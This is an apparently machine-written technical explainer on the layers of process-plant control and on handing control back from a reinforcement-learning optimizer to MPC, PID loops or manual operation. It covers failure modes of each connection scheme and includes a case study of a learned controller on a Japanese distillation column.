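# Stepping down from a learned optimizer to model predictive control, PID and manual operation in process plants

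## The layers of control in a plant and the place of a learned optimizer

Process control means keeping a running plant at chosen temperatures, pressures, flows, levels and compositions while feeds, weather and equipment change. A large plant may have several thousand feedback loops (Seborg, *Automation and Control of Chemical and Petrochemical Plants*), which engineers arrange in layers rather than design as one controller. Fast, simple controllers at the bottom each keep one measurement at its target value, the setpoint. Slower controllers above them coordinate many measurements and search for cheaper or more productive operating conditions.

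In some chemical plants and cooling systems, a learned optimizer now does part of the upper layers' work. This is a controller trained by reinforcement learning to choose setpoints or valve positions that improve an economic or energy objective. When it fails or operators switch it off, control passes down to the simpler layers and, as a last resort, to a person.

A distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, illustrates these layers. Steam heats the liquid at the base, vapour climbs through a stack of trays, and a condenser at the top turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as product. The rest, the reflux, runs back down over the trays and washes the heavier component out of the rising vapour. More reflux gives a purer product but uses more steam. Apart from the feed valve, the column has five valves: reflux, steam, top product, bottom product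 and cooling water to the condenser.

### Valves and PID loops

In manual control, a person sets those valve positions directly, with no feedback loop in between. Large continuous plants began this way, with one operator for each valve. According to Skogestad (2023), *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, this soon became impractical, and process control developed as a discipline from about 1920.

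A feedback loop replaces the operator's hand with three pieces of equipment, which AIChE's *Understand Advanced Process Control* (2016), a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists as a measuring instrument, a controller and an actuator, usually a valve. The controller takes the error e, the setpoint minus the measurement, and computes the valve signal u from it. Nearly always it uses some version of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) law:

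u(t) = ū + Kc [ e(t) + (1/τI) ∫ e dt + τD de/dt ]

Here ū is a constant bias, Kc the controller gain, τI the integral time and τD the derivative time. For example, a loop might adjust the steam valve to hold the temperature at the base of the column, with a gain of 2% of valve travel per degree, an integral time of ten minutes and a derivative time of one minute. If the temperature drops one degree below setpoint and stays there, the proportional term opens the valve by 2% at once, and the integral term adds another 2% every ten minutes while the error lasts. The derivative term acts only while the error is changing. If the temperature were falling by half a degree a minute, this term would add 1%.

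The history of the integral term matters for stepping down. Controllers of the 1920s had only the proportional term, and they settled with a lasting offset because holding the valve at an opening other than ū required an error. Operators removed the offset by adjusting ū themselves. The mechanism that took over this job was first called "automatic reset" and became the integral term. Engineers in process plants often leave out the derivative term. Seborg estimates that 85–95% of control loops use PI or PID control.

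A PID loop needs very little knowledge of the plant. An engineer tunes it on the running unit, or from a rough model with one gain, one time constant and one delay. The tuning assumes that the valve moves on command and has travel left, and that the plant responds to the valve about as strongly as it did when the loop was tuned. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, explain that such tuning has usually been good enough because plants have often run around a known setpoint, where their behaviour is roughly linear.

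Engineers call these loops regulatory control. They run in the distributed control system (DCS), the computers and operator stations that people use to monitor and operate the plant. The first DCS, which appeared in 1975, spread the loops over many small computers, each handling perhaps 8 to 16 variables.

### Cascades and the spacing of layers

Skogestad describes the cascade of loops that usually holds the purity of the top product. A composition controller sends a setpoint to a temperature controller, which sends a setpoint to a reflux flow controller, which moves the valve. If the pressure behind the valve changes, the flow controller corrects the flow before the change has much effect on the trays. The flow loop also compensates for the curved relation between valve opening and flow, so the temperature controller can work as if the reflux followed its setpoint.

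That simplification holds only if the inner loop settles before the outer loop moves again. A loop that behaves as a first-order system with time constant τ completes a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of a setpoint change in time t, which is 63% after one time constant and 98% after four. Skogestad's rule of thumb is therefore to make each loop at least four times slower than the one inside it, and preferably ten times. With a factor of ten, if a flow loop has a time constant of 10 seconds, the temperature loop around it would have a time constant of 100 seconds and the composition loop around that about 17 minutes. At a factor of three or less, the loops start to interact and oscillate.

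The gap in speed between the flow loop and the temperature loop can shrink even if nobody changes the tuning. If the flow responds less strongly to the valve than it used to, the flow loop slows down.

### Linear model predictive control

The column has two purities to control, top and bottom, and reflux and steam each affect both, so single loops can work against each other. Model predictive control (MPC) handles the variables together. At every step, it uses a model to predict the plant's response and computes a sequence of future adjustments. Linear MPC uses a linear model, which engineers usually identify from plant tests by stepping one input at a time and recording the response. These inputs are mostly PID setpoints, so the model describes the column together with its PID loops.

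A common form of model is a list of step-response coefficients. In *Model Predictive Control*, a chapter of their process control textbook, Seborg and colleagues (2011) work an example with a final gain of 5, a time constant of 15 minutes and a delay of 3 minutes. After a unit step in the input, the output has risen by 0.32 at four minutes, 1.86 at ten, 4.17 at thirty and 4.97 at eighty. A step of 3 produces three times the change, ending at 15. The model is linear because the same coefficients apply whatever state the plant is in when the step occurs.

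From the coefficients the controller predicts each output over a horizon of future steps. The prediction has two parts, the effect of moves already made and the effect of moves still to be chosen. It then picks the moves that minimise a cost of the form

J = Σ [ (y − ys)ᵀ Q (y − ys) + Δuᵀ R Δu ]

in which y − ys is the vector of predicted deviations from setpoint, Δu the vector of input moves, and Q and R are weights that the engineer sets. Limits on inputs and outputs enter the calculation directly, so the controller can act before the plant reaches them. It sends only the first move to the plant. At the next step it takes new measurements and solves the whole problem again, a procedure known as the receding horizon. It also compares the latest measurement with what the model had predicted and, in the usual scheme, adds the difference to every future prediction. This bias correction absorbs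 a good deal of model error, though Seborg and colleagues warn that inaccurate predictions can leave the plant worse off than no predictions at all.

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) traces industrial use back to the 1970s and counts more than 4,500 applications by the end of 1999, mostly in refineries and petrochemical plants. The technology has spread more slowly in other process industries, and many plants have PID loops with no model predictive controller above them.

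In Skogestad's account, the supervisory layer, where MPC sits, also supports the regulatory layer by keeping valves away from fully open or fully closed. Without MPC, the operators have to do this themselves.

### Real-time optimization

Something has to supply the setpoints that MPC follows. Real-time optimization (RTO) calculates them by minimising an operating cost, such as

J = pF·F − pP·P + pQ·Q

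where F, P and Q are the flows of feed, product and energy and each p is a price. It typically uses a nonlinear model of the plant at steady state. For the column, RTO weighs the value of extra product against the steam it takes to make it. Skogestad notes that most plants have no such layer, so that people do the economic optimization by hand or engineers build it into the control layer.

Qin and Badgwell observe that the economic operating point of a typical unit often lies where several constraints meet, such as a purity limit and a valve limit. Plants run some distance from that point because disturbances would push them past the limits. Better control reduces the swings and lets operators move the setpoint closer to the limits, and most of the economic benefit of MPC comes from that shift.

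| Layer | What it sets | Typical interval | What it relies on below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time optimization | Setpoints for MPC | An hour; a day for a whole site | MPC reaches the setpoints and the plant settles |
| Linear MPC | Setpoints for PID loops | A minute | The loops are on, respond as they did in the plant tests, and settle between moves |
| PID | Valve signals | A second or less | The valve obeys and has travel left |
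| Manual | Valve positions | Whenever the operator acts | The plant stays put, or drifts slowly enough for a person to correct |

Manual operation relies more on the plant's own stability than the other layers do. Some parts of a plant keep drifting when the valves are held still. The liquid level in the base of the column keeps rising or falling if inflow and outflow differ even slightly, and a reactor that produces heat may need constant correction to stay at its temperature.

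### The safety instrumented system

The safety instrumented system is separate from all these layers and does not control the plant in the ordinary sense. If the pressure in the column passes a set limit, it shuts off the steam, which engineers call tripping the plant. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), process control keeps the plant within its normal operating limits, while trips guard the wider safe operating limits and bring the equipment to a safe state.

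The safety instrumented system has its own hardware. *Functional Safety* (2009), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the international standard IEC 61511, defines this hardware as everything from the sensors to the final elements, which are typically valves. According to the 61508 Association (2017), an industry body for functional safety, the main reason to keep this system separate from the control system is to reduce the chance that one fault or design mistake disables both.

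Losing an upper layer can still do harm despite this protection. HSE notes that failures in ordinary control systems can raise the rate of demands on the safety system, and it accepts no claimed failure rate lower than one in 100,000 hours, about eleven years, for a control system that is not safety related. A plant that depends on a learned optimizer will therefore probably lose it at some point, and a trip is a costly way to deal with the loss.

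### What a learned optimizer adds

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller receives the state of the plant (for the column, its temperatures, flows, levels and compositions), chooses an action, such as new setpoints for reflux and steam, and receives a numerical reward. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions cost, deviation from setpoint and safety as factors that designers use to define the reward.

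A policy trained like this is not rewarded for staying where the plant has usually run unless the designer builds that into the reward, so it may choose an unfamiliar operating point to save a little more steam. Bloor and colleagues note that developers typically train on simulators for safety, and a simulator lets the policy try conditions that no shift supervisor would have allowed on the real unit. If the best conditions lie in a corner between constraints, training will tend to move the policy there.

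The optimizer may also pursue a high reward that isn't real. Many algorithms learn to estimate the long-run reward for each action in each state. Devarakonda and colleagues describe how one of them can overestimate this value in places, creating false peaks that the policy then exploits. Later algorithms smooth out these peaks. An inaccurate simulator causes similar harm, which smoothing the estimate does not fix.

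Engineers decide how far a learned optimizer in a real plant strays from normal conditions, and they can limit its actions or penalise the distance. Conventional optimization also pushes towards constraints, but linear MPC plans with a model built from tests on the plant itself, so its engineers at least know where the model came from. A policy trained by exploring a simulator has no such basis in plant tests.

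A learned optimizer can connect at different layers of control. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes machine learning that supplies setpoints in place of real-time optimization (RTO), or a feedback law in place of model predictive control (MPC). The choice affects which layers remain when operators remove the learned optimizer.

### Stepping down

An operating point is the set of temperatures, flows, levels, compositions and valve positions at which a plant is running. The base case is the operating point for which engineers designed the conventional controllers and on which operators trained. A step-down is a transfer of control from one layer to the next simpler one. A plant with all four layers steps down from the learned optimizer to linear MPC, then to PID, then to manual control. A plant without MPC steps down from the optimizer directly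 to its PID loops.

In a conventional plant, losing an upper control layer often causes little disruption, because the layers are connected by setpoints and the lower layer can keep using the last ones it received. According to Skogestad (2004), in *Control structure design for complete chemical plants*, the regulatory layer is meant to keep the plant from drifting too far from its nominal operating point, so that the supervisory layer or the operators can handle disturbances. It can do this when the last setpoints are near that point.

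Suppose instead that a learned optimizer has been running the column at low pressure. Many mixtures separate more easily at low pressure, so the same purity takes less steam. The optimizer has lowered the pressure until the cooling water valve is almost wide open, and has cut the reflux until the product only just meets its specification. When the optimizer stops, the pressure controller has almost no valve travel left, and a warm afternoon is enough to push the pressure up. MPC, if the plant has it, predicts with coefficients from tests at the old, higher pressure. The operator may never have seen these tray temperatures.

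The column might still stay under control, or the lower layers might slowly lose control of it over an hour in which every screen looks nearly normal. Moving back to the base case is also risky, since the same lower layers would have to steer the plant through conditions they were not designed for. So the question at each layer is whether, when the optimizer is no longer running, the next layer can hold the plant where it is or the plant must first be moved. "Hold" will need an exact definition before anyone can calculate with it.

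## Ways of connecting a learned controller, and what remains when it is removed

Learned controllers differ in which part of the control system they write to. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) classifies controllers for heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) by the variable that the policy writes. The chain of sensor, controller, actuator and plant is the same in every class. In process plants, the policy can write setpoints or valve positions, tune PID gains or an MPC, or add its output to that of a conventional controller.

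When the learned controller is removed, a conventional controller has a setpoint, a tuning and a memory. The tuning is the gains of a PID loop, or the weights and model of an MPC. The memory is the accumulated integral term of a PID loop, or the recent moves and latest bias correction of an MPC. Any of these can be wrong for the plant's current operating point. In the formulas below, sₜ is the measurements the policy receives at step t, π is the policy, and Π is a function that clips a value to permitted limits.

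### Writing setpoints

Here the policy replaces the person or the optimization layer that would otherwise choose the targets:

ysₜ = Π( π(sₜ) )

The PID loop then applies its usual law to the error e = ys − y, or the MPC uses ys in its usual cost function. Both keep the tuning engineers gave them. The policy acts far less often than the loop below it, typically once in many sampling intervals.

When operators cut the policy, the last setpoint stays in the loop. The valve doesn't jump, because the loop has been moving it all along and the integral term already matches its position. However, the setpoint no longer gets the policy's slow corrections. In the low-pressure column, the policy would have raised the pressure setpoint on a warm afternoon, but with the setpoint frozen, the loop cannot reach it. The loop's gains were also tuned at the old, higher pressure.

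Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues give a building example from Brandi and colleagues, whose policy saved 5–12% of heating energy by setting the temperature of the water supplied to the heating units while local loops tracked it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also describe a design that engineers can introduce in stages, from monitoring to suggested adjustments to automatic setpoint changes. An operator who distrusts the automatic changes can go back to reading suggestions while the local loops keep running. Google's cooling systems also write setpoints, and the next section describes what they fall back to.

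### Writing valve positions

A policy can also take over the feedback itself:

uₜ = Π( π(sₜ) )

When a learned controller sets valve positions directly, the PID loops for those valves are off, or they compute signals that don't reach the valves. A learned controller on a distillation column at an ENEOS plant in Japan works this way. When the controller is removed, only its last valve positions remain. The PID loops still have setpoints for the base case, and their integral terms are out of date. Until someone corrects both and turns the loops on, the plant is in manual control at a point that the operators did not choose.

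A learned controller rarely replaces the existing controls completely, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out. Designers usually keep a simple layer under the policy that adjusts its actions to respect equipment limits. This layer remains when the policy is removed, but it doesn't help hold the plant steady because it has no target to return it to.

In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed a policy of this kind. They used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation in which a controller must bring an output to 70 while limiting energy use and wear. Its three inputs are velocity, gain (unrelated to controller gains) and shift. A baseline PI controller that moved only velocity, with gain and shift fixed at neutral, received a total reward of −291.56, where closer to zero is better. The best learned policy drove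 gain to −1 and shift to +1, the ends of their ranges, and received −204.92. Gu and colleagues then discarded the policy, fixed gain and shift at those values, retuned the PI controller by searching 100 combinations of its gains, and got −203.46.

In this simulation, a PI loop could hold a point that a learned policy had found, once someone had retuned the loop there. Gu and colleagues ran each PI controller at the settings they had tuned it for, so the results don't show how the old gains, which are all an operator has when stepping down without warning, would have behaved at the new settings. The experiment also gives a reason to expect that some learned controllers will have to be removed. Gu and colleagues trained 50 policies from scratch with each of three algorithms, and with two of the algorithms, including the one that found the best policy, the runs split into clear successes and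 clear failures. One failed policy drove the output to 100.

### Tuning PID loops

Many researchers leave the PID loop in charge of the valve and let the policy adjust its gains. One version computes the gains afresh at every step:

(Kc, τI, τD)ₜ = π(sₜ)

Δuₜ = Kc [ (eₜ − eₜ₋₁) + (Δt/τI) eₜ + (τD/Δt)(eₜ − 2eₜ₋₁ + eₜ₋₂) ]

This velocity form of the PID law computes a change in the valve signal instead of the signal itself, so a sudden change of gain does not jerk the valve. In another version, from *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026), the policy outputs a small change in the gains, aₜ, and the update Kₜ = Π(Kₜ₋₁ + aₜ) clips each gain to fixed bounds.

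Removing the policy leaves a working loop with a correct setpoint and integral term, but its gains may be wrong. If nobody intervenes, the controller keeps the last learned gains, which may suit only the operating point the plant is about to leave. Suppose steam has half its usual effect on the column's base temperature at low pressure, so the policy has doubled that loop's gain from 2% to 4% of valve travel per degree. If operators freeze the gain at 4% and return the column to its old pressure, the loop reacts twice as strongly as its designers intended. If they restore the 2% gain at once, the loop is only half as strong as it should be until the column reaches its old pressure.

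Bloor and colleagues developed **Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning**, and their tests show how serious the problem can get. They simulated a stirred reactor in which A turns into the desired product B, and B turns into unwanted C. One PID loop adjusted the coolant temperature, between 290 and 450 K, to control the concentration of B. Another adjusted the inlet flow to control the volume. The policy was a small neural network with three layers of 16 neurons. It read the present and two previous values of the measurements and setpoints, and set the gains of both loops. The reward penalised squared setpoint error and control effort. Bloor and colleagues trained the network by random search followed by a particle swarm, a method that moves a population of candidate networks towards the best found so far. Training took about ten minutes on a laptop.

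Bloor and colleagues compared the learned tuner with two baselines. The first was a network that set the coolant temperature and inlet flow directly, which needed 128 neurons per layer to train comparably. The second was a PID controller with fixed gains, optimised on the same nine training setpoints, with concentrations of B from 0.1 to 0.8 mol/m³. The test setpoints were 0.075, just outside that range, then 0.45 and 0.75. The learned tuner scored −1.33, the fixed PID −1.77 and the direct network −2.08. Bloor and colleagues call the advantage over fixed gains marginal and say it could come from an over-tuned controller. In another test, they raised the feed concentration of A without giving the controllers a measurement of the change. The learned tuner scored −1.38 and the direct network −1.76.

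The most informative test for stepping down raised the concentration of B to 0.88 mol/m³, close to the reactor's maximum. Above a coolant temperature of about 390 K, the second reaction consumes B faster, so the concentration of B levels off, peaks and then falls as the coolant gets hotter. A controller needs a smaller gain where the concentration levels off, and a gain of the opposite sign beyond the peak.

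| Controller | Score on the schedule from 0.45 to 0.88 mol/m³ |
|---|---|
| PID with fixed gains | −6.81 |
| Learned tuner, original training range | −4.04 |
| Learned tuner, training range extended to the peak | −2.07 |

The fixed PID and the original tuner both became unstable because their gains stayed large and positive. Only the tuner with the extended training lowered its gain enough to settle.

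Suppose an operator cuts the extended tuner while the reactor is near the peak. Restoring the original fixed gains makes the loop unstable, as in the first row of the table. Keeping the last learned gains holds the reactor at first, but they are too weak for the return to 0.45. If the reactor had gone past the peak and the policy had made the gain negative, which the bounds allowed down to −5, keeping that gain would push the concentration away from its setpoint as soon as the reactor crossed back. No single set of gains with integral action works on both sides of the peak. The operator or an automatic schedule has to change the gains during the return.

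**Stored gains and gain schedules.** A common safeguard is to store the original gains. Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021), in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, restore them during training whenever a running measure of performance passes a set multiple of a benchmark. This protects the plant as long as the stored gains can stabilise it from wherever the policy has taken it. They normally can near the base case, but they would not at Bloor's peak.

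Gain scheduling is a better fallback than fixed PID gains for a plant whose operating conditions change. It keeps a table of gains for different conditions and needs no neural network to run, so engineers could record the learned gains in the table and keep using it after removing the policy. It is also the most important baseline for learned tuning. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that learned tuning removed the offsets that fixed PID gains produced in a simulated reactor with a decaying and regenerating catalyst, but they left the comparison with gain scheduling to future work.

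*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Plantwide Control* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger simulation, in which a network set the gains of the PID loops on a reactor, a distillation column and a recycle stream. The paper leaves having the network choose setpoints for later work. On an unseen test with two setpoint changes and a disturbance, the integrated squared error in the column's top product was 0.033 with learned gains and 0.035 with fixed gains from relay tuning, a standard method that makes each loop oscillate briefly and calculates the gains from the response. A nonlinear MPC reduced the error to 0.017 because it adjusted the reactor's jacket temperature as well as the reflux.

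They then lowered the catalyst's activity in the simulated plant and fouled the cooling jacket so that it transferred less heat, without giving the controllers any information about these changes. The MPC's error grew as the catalyst decayed, because its model no longer matched the plant and it depended on the jacket temperature. The PID loops, with learned or fixed gains, held steady until the decay was severe. Fouling had little effect on most of the controllers until it was severe. At these setpoints, going back from the learned tuner to relay-tuned gains would have raised the error by only about 6%. The performance lost by removing a tuner seems to depend mainly on how far the plant has moved from the conditions under which somebody last tuned it by hand.

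Tests on physical equipment are much rarer than simulations. Dogru (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Process Control Under Sensory Uncertainty*, built a PID tuner that starts from step-response models, the same kind that linear MPC uses, and then learns online how the real plant differs from them. The tuner is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that judges each choice only by its immediate result. Dogru ran it on a laboratory system of tanks with nonlinear behaviour, including through a connection to DeltaV, a commercial DCS. The PID loop and its gains sit in the plant's own control system, so if the tuner's computer stops, the loop keeps running with the last gains the tuner wrote, unless somebody has arranged for the DCS to replace them.

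More researchers have tried reinforcement learning in buildings, but Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a count by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies had reached a real building. In one real building, Silvestri and colleagues' policy improved indoor temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller during a two-month cooling season, without using more energy. When everything works, a building that went back to rule-based control would lose that improvement but probably suffer no other harm.

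*Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) describes simulations of learned tuning on systems that are unstable without control. On such a system, a gain that is too low loses control of the plant, as does one that is too high, so restoring the cautious gains is not a safe general rule.

### Learned operation recipes

Batch reactors have no steady operating point, so operators run them by a recipe, a list of steps such as "ramp the feed at this rate until the level reaches that value". PID loops track the temperatures that the recipe sets. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, let a policy choose the numbers in the recipe, including setpoints and PID gains, while the recipe's structure stays fixed.

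The simulated polymerisation reactor is fed monomer and water and cooled by a jacket and an external heat exchanger. The recipe has three phases and 14 parameters. In each phase, the policy sets the temperature setpoint and the proportional and integral gains of the outer temperature loop. In the first two phases, it also sets the slope of the feed ramp and the conditions that end the phase. It chooses these values one at a time, based on the reactor's state and the values already chosen, and receives a reward only at the end of each phase.

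Brandner and Lucia tested the result on 50 batches with different starting conditions. The learned recipes were on average more than an hour faster than a hand-tuned fixed recipe, and none of them broke a constraint. For comparison, they trained 288 policies that set the reactor's inputs directly. Only 58 of these finished all 50 batches, and the best of them broke constraints in 1.54% of all states. A nonlinear MPC with a perfect model was faster still, but no real plant could match that benchmark.

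If the policy stops in the middle of a phase, the loops can finish that phase with the parameters already set. For the next phase, operators would have to take values from the manual recipe, but those values suit a batch that has followed that recipe from the start. The resulting combination may never have been run before. Removing the policy between batches avoids this, because operators can then run the whole manual recipe, which they already know.

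### Tuning an MPC

A policy can adjust MPC in the same way as it adjusts PID. Garcés and colleagues keep a fixed linear model, xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ, and let the policy change the weights in the cost:

J = Σ wy (y − ys)² + Σ wΔu (Δu)²

Wₖ₊₁ = Π( Wₖ + aₖ ), where W = (wy, wΔu)

Here wy and wΔu serve as Q and R, and a larger wΔu makes the controller more cautious. While the policy runs, the MPC still predicts, keeps the inputs within their limits and computes every move. In another variant, the policy chooses an index j, and the MPC predicts with the model (Aⱼ, Bⱼ) from a stored set.

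After removal, the last weights or the last selected model stay in use. The weights are the less obvious danger, because a policy can use them to cover up a bad model. Consider an MPC that looks one step ahead at a plant with one input and one output, which settles completely between moves. The model's steady-state gain, the final change in output per unit change in input, is g. Minimising J gives the move

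Δu = wy g e / (wy g² + wΔu)

If the plant's true gain is G, the error at the next step is e(1 − GΔu/e). In this example, g = 1 and wy = 1, and the true gain is 1 at the base case and 5 at the learned operating point.

| Weight wΔu | Error after one step, base case (G = 1) | Error after one step, learned point (G = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the original value | 0.5 e | −1.5 e |
| 4, the learned value | 0.8 e | 0 |

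With the original weight, the error at the learned point changes sign and grows by half at every step, so the loop is unstable. By raising the weight to 4, the policy makes the MPC work perfectly at the learned point, although its model is wrong by a factor of five. If the policy is removed but the learned weight is kept, the plant is safe at the learned point, and the controller is only slow back at the base case. If somebody restores the original weight too early, the plant becomes unstable. A real MPC with a long horizon and many variables is harder to analyse, but there too the plant should return to the base case before the original tuning is restored, or the tuning should be restored in steps along the way.

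Conversely, where the plant responds weakly at the learned point, the policy will tend to make the MPC more aggressive, and the dangerous choice is then to keep that setting as the plant moves back.

Garcés and colleagues compared learned tuning of PID and MPC on a nonlinear system under cyberattacks such as false sensor data. The learned MPC tuner was highly resilient in steady state but took longer to train than the PID tuner. Dogru also built an MPC tuner, trained it first on step-response models, and combined it with a PID tuner in a proof of concept on laboratory equipment. Neither study reports a test in which the tuner stops and the MPC continues with its last weights.

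### Adding to a conventional controller's output

The last arrangement runs both controllers at once. In the weighted-sum form the valve receives a mixture of the conventional signal uc and the policy's signal:

u = (1 − w) uc + w π(s), with w between 0 and 1

In the residual form the policy adds a limited correction δ:

u = uc + δ(s), with |δ| ≤ δmax

Alastanos, Hedrick and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Development of Algorithms for Augmenting and Replacing Conventional Process Control*, used the weighted sum to bring a policy into service gradually. In their simulated reactor, a PID controller started with full control and the policy learned from its moves. The policy estimated its own expected return. The reward was a quadratic penalty, so the best possible return was zero. As the estimate approached zero, the policy's weight rose and the PID controller's fell. They also slowly changed the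 simulated plant to find out when the policy would need to resume learning.

A later version bases the weight on measured performance instead. Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Synergistic Integration of Reinforcement Learning with Conventional Process Control*, scores both controllers over a moving window in which recent results count for more, and adds short-term trends so that the weight can shift quickly. The test used a simulated solid oxide cell plant that switches between making hydrogen and making power, where cascaded PID loops had trouble controlling the temperature at the outlet of the cell stack. The policy learned to outperform the loops. When conditions were unfamiliar and the policy performed worse, the weight moved back to the PID loops. *Augmented Control Using Reinforcement Learning and Conventional Process Control* (2023), which covers an earlier stage of this work, also proposes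 a weighting based on game theory that can use expert advice.

This automatic return is the closest any of these designs comes to a planned step-down. It works best while the policy is still learning and the PID loops have a substantial share of the control. Once w is close to 1, the loops barely affect the plant, and the evidence about how well they perform gets old. If the policy has meanwhile moved the plant to a new operating point, the loops' good performance at the old one may be weak evidence that they can take over.

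Suppose that in the column's temperature loop the PID controller's output is a steam valve opening of 40%, the policy's output is 60%, and w is 0.7. The valve sits at 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 54%. If the policy is removed, the valve drops to 40%, and the integral term has to make up the missing 14 points. With a gain of 2% per degree and an integral time of ten minutes, this takes an accumulated error of 14 × 10 / 2 = 70 degree-minutes, for example 3.5 degrees below setpoint for twenty minutes. Presetting the integral term at the switch avoids most of this error, as "Transferring control without a jolt" explains.

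Presetting can't restore the policy's feedback. Near the operating point, the policy also reacts to errors, say by 6% per degree. The combined reaction is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8% per degree, and it falls to 2% when the policy is removed. If the plant is stable on its own, the weaker reaction only slows correction. But if a reactor needs at least 3% per degree to keep its temperature from running away, the temperature will run away after the policy is removed, even if the valve signal changes smoothly.

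The residual form limits the first kind of loss by design. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on engine control, keeps the correction small so that the policy explores only close to a proven controller. *Residual MPC* (2025) does something similar for walking robots, with an MPC as the base. In a process plant, if the correction were limited to, say, 5% of valve travel, removing it would take away at most that much. But a small correction can change steeply with the measurements, and then it may provide much of the stabilisation. A plant that uses one should test the base controller alone at the operating point rather than rely on the limit.

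### The five arrangements compared

| The policy... | Conventional layer while the policy runs | What remains after removal | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes setpoints | PID or MPC controls the plant with its own tuning | Last setpoints, original gains or weights, valid integral term | Frozen setpoints become unreachable; original tuning may not suit the point |
| writes valve positions | Loops are off or have no effect | Last valve positions, original gains, old setpoints and outdated integral terms | Plant is in manual control until someone prepares the loops and turns them on |
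| tunes PID gains | PID loops move the valves with changing gains | Valid setpoint and integral term, with the last learned gains or restored original ones | Learned gains fail on the way back; original gains fail at the learned point |
| tunes MPC weights or selects its model | MPC plans every move | Last weights or last selected model | Weights that hid a model error suit only one point; the wrong model stays in use |
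| adds to a conventional output | Conventional controller supplies part of the signal | Original tuning, with an integral term that accounts for only part of the valve position | Loss of steady action and of the policy's feedback |

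## What deployed systems fall back to

A few companies have let a learned controller run real equipment and have published some information about how they take back control from it. The most detailed accounts cover a distillation column in Japan, the cooling of Google's data centres, and two chiller plants that cool large buildings. Nearly all the information, and every savings figure below, comes from the companies that built, sold or used these systems.

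### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker, distils butadiene to separate it from hydrocarbons with similar boiling points. On one column at its Yokkaichi plant, operators used two valves to keep the liquid level steady and heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, which saved steam. Changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance. Operators adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa.

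Plant staff had tried to automate this job with the DCS and with advanced process control (APC), the industry's name for MPC and related controllers above the PID loops. They recall in Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* that neither worked. Yokogawa, whose DCS the plant uses, proposed a learned controller in 2020. It trained the policy with Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

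The policy took over the valves in stages. As Yokogawa (2022) describes, engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy on it. They then checked the policy against past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it responded to problems. For the next six months it only recommended valve settings on the live plant, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. An operator who disagreed could step down by not entering the setting. Operators also saw the conditions at which the policy would run the column while they were still moving the valves themselves, which is useful practice for anyone who may have to take over later.

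The policy moved the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no off-spec product in that time. Yokogawa's press release says only that "basically, no human intervention was required". Rule-based limits constrained the policy's moves, and the plant kept its existing alarms and the interlocks that block or stop equipment in unsafe conditions.

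An operator can stop the AI at any time and return to what plant staff call normal DCS operation. For these two valves, that means manual control, with no intermediate fallback to linear MPC or PID. Yokogawa lists the column among areas where neither PID nor APC could be applied and operators had to work out each valve setting and enter it themselves.

How long the operator has to act depends on how fast the level drifts. The policy keeps the level within 5% of its target. If the uncorrected level moved by a third of a percent per minute, it would take 15 minutes to leave that band from the target, but only three if it were already 4% above the target and rising.

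Operators decided when to fall back, and in the first weeks they weren't sure of their judgement. One member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls during the 35 days from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A colleague adds that a person cannot operate both valves at the same time, as the policy can. An operator who takes over therefore can't copy the policy and has to return to the older, slower way of running the column.

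Yokogawa (2023) reports that over almost a year, with outdoor temperatures varying by about 40°C, the policy used 40% less steam than manual control. The comparison covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. At that ratio, an operator who returns to manual control has to raise this steam flow by two thirds, from 60 units to 100. The boilers and the steam valve must still be able to supply it, which is easy to overlook if the site has since found other uses for the steam.

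By 2026 the policy had been in use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns and maintenance, and ENEOS had attributed no problems to the model. Operators used to make one adjustment every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year, but someone who joined the crew after 2022 may have made very few.

Besides simpler control layers, the plant can fall back to an older version of the policy. Staff were building a new version and planned to return to the current one if the new one didn't work. This protects the plant against a bad update, but not against a broken sensor or a change in the plant that causes both versions to choose the wrong actions.

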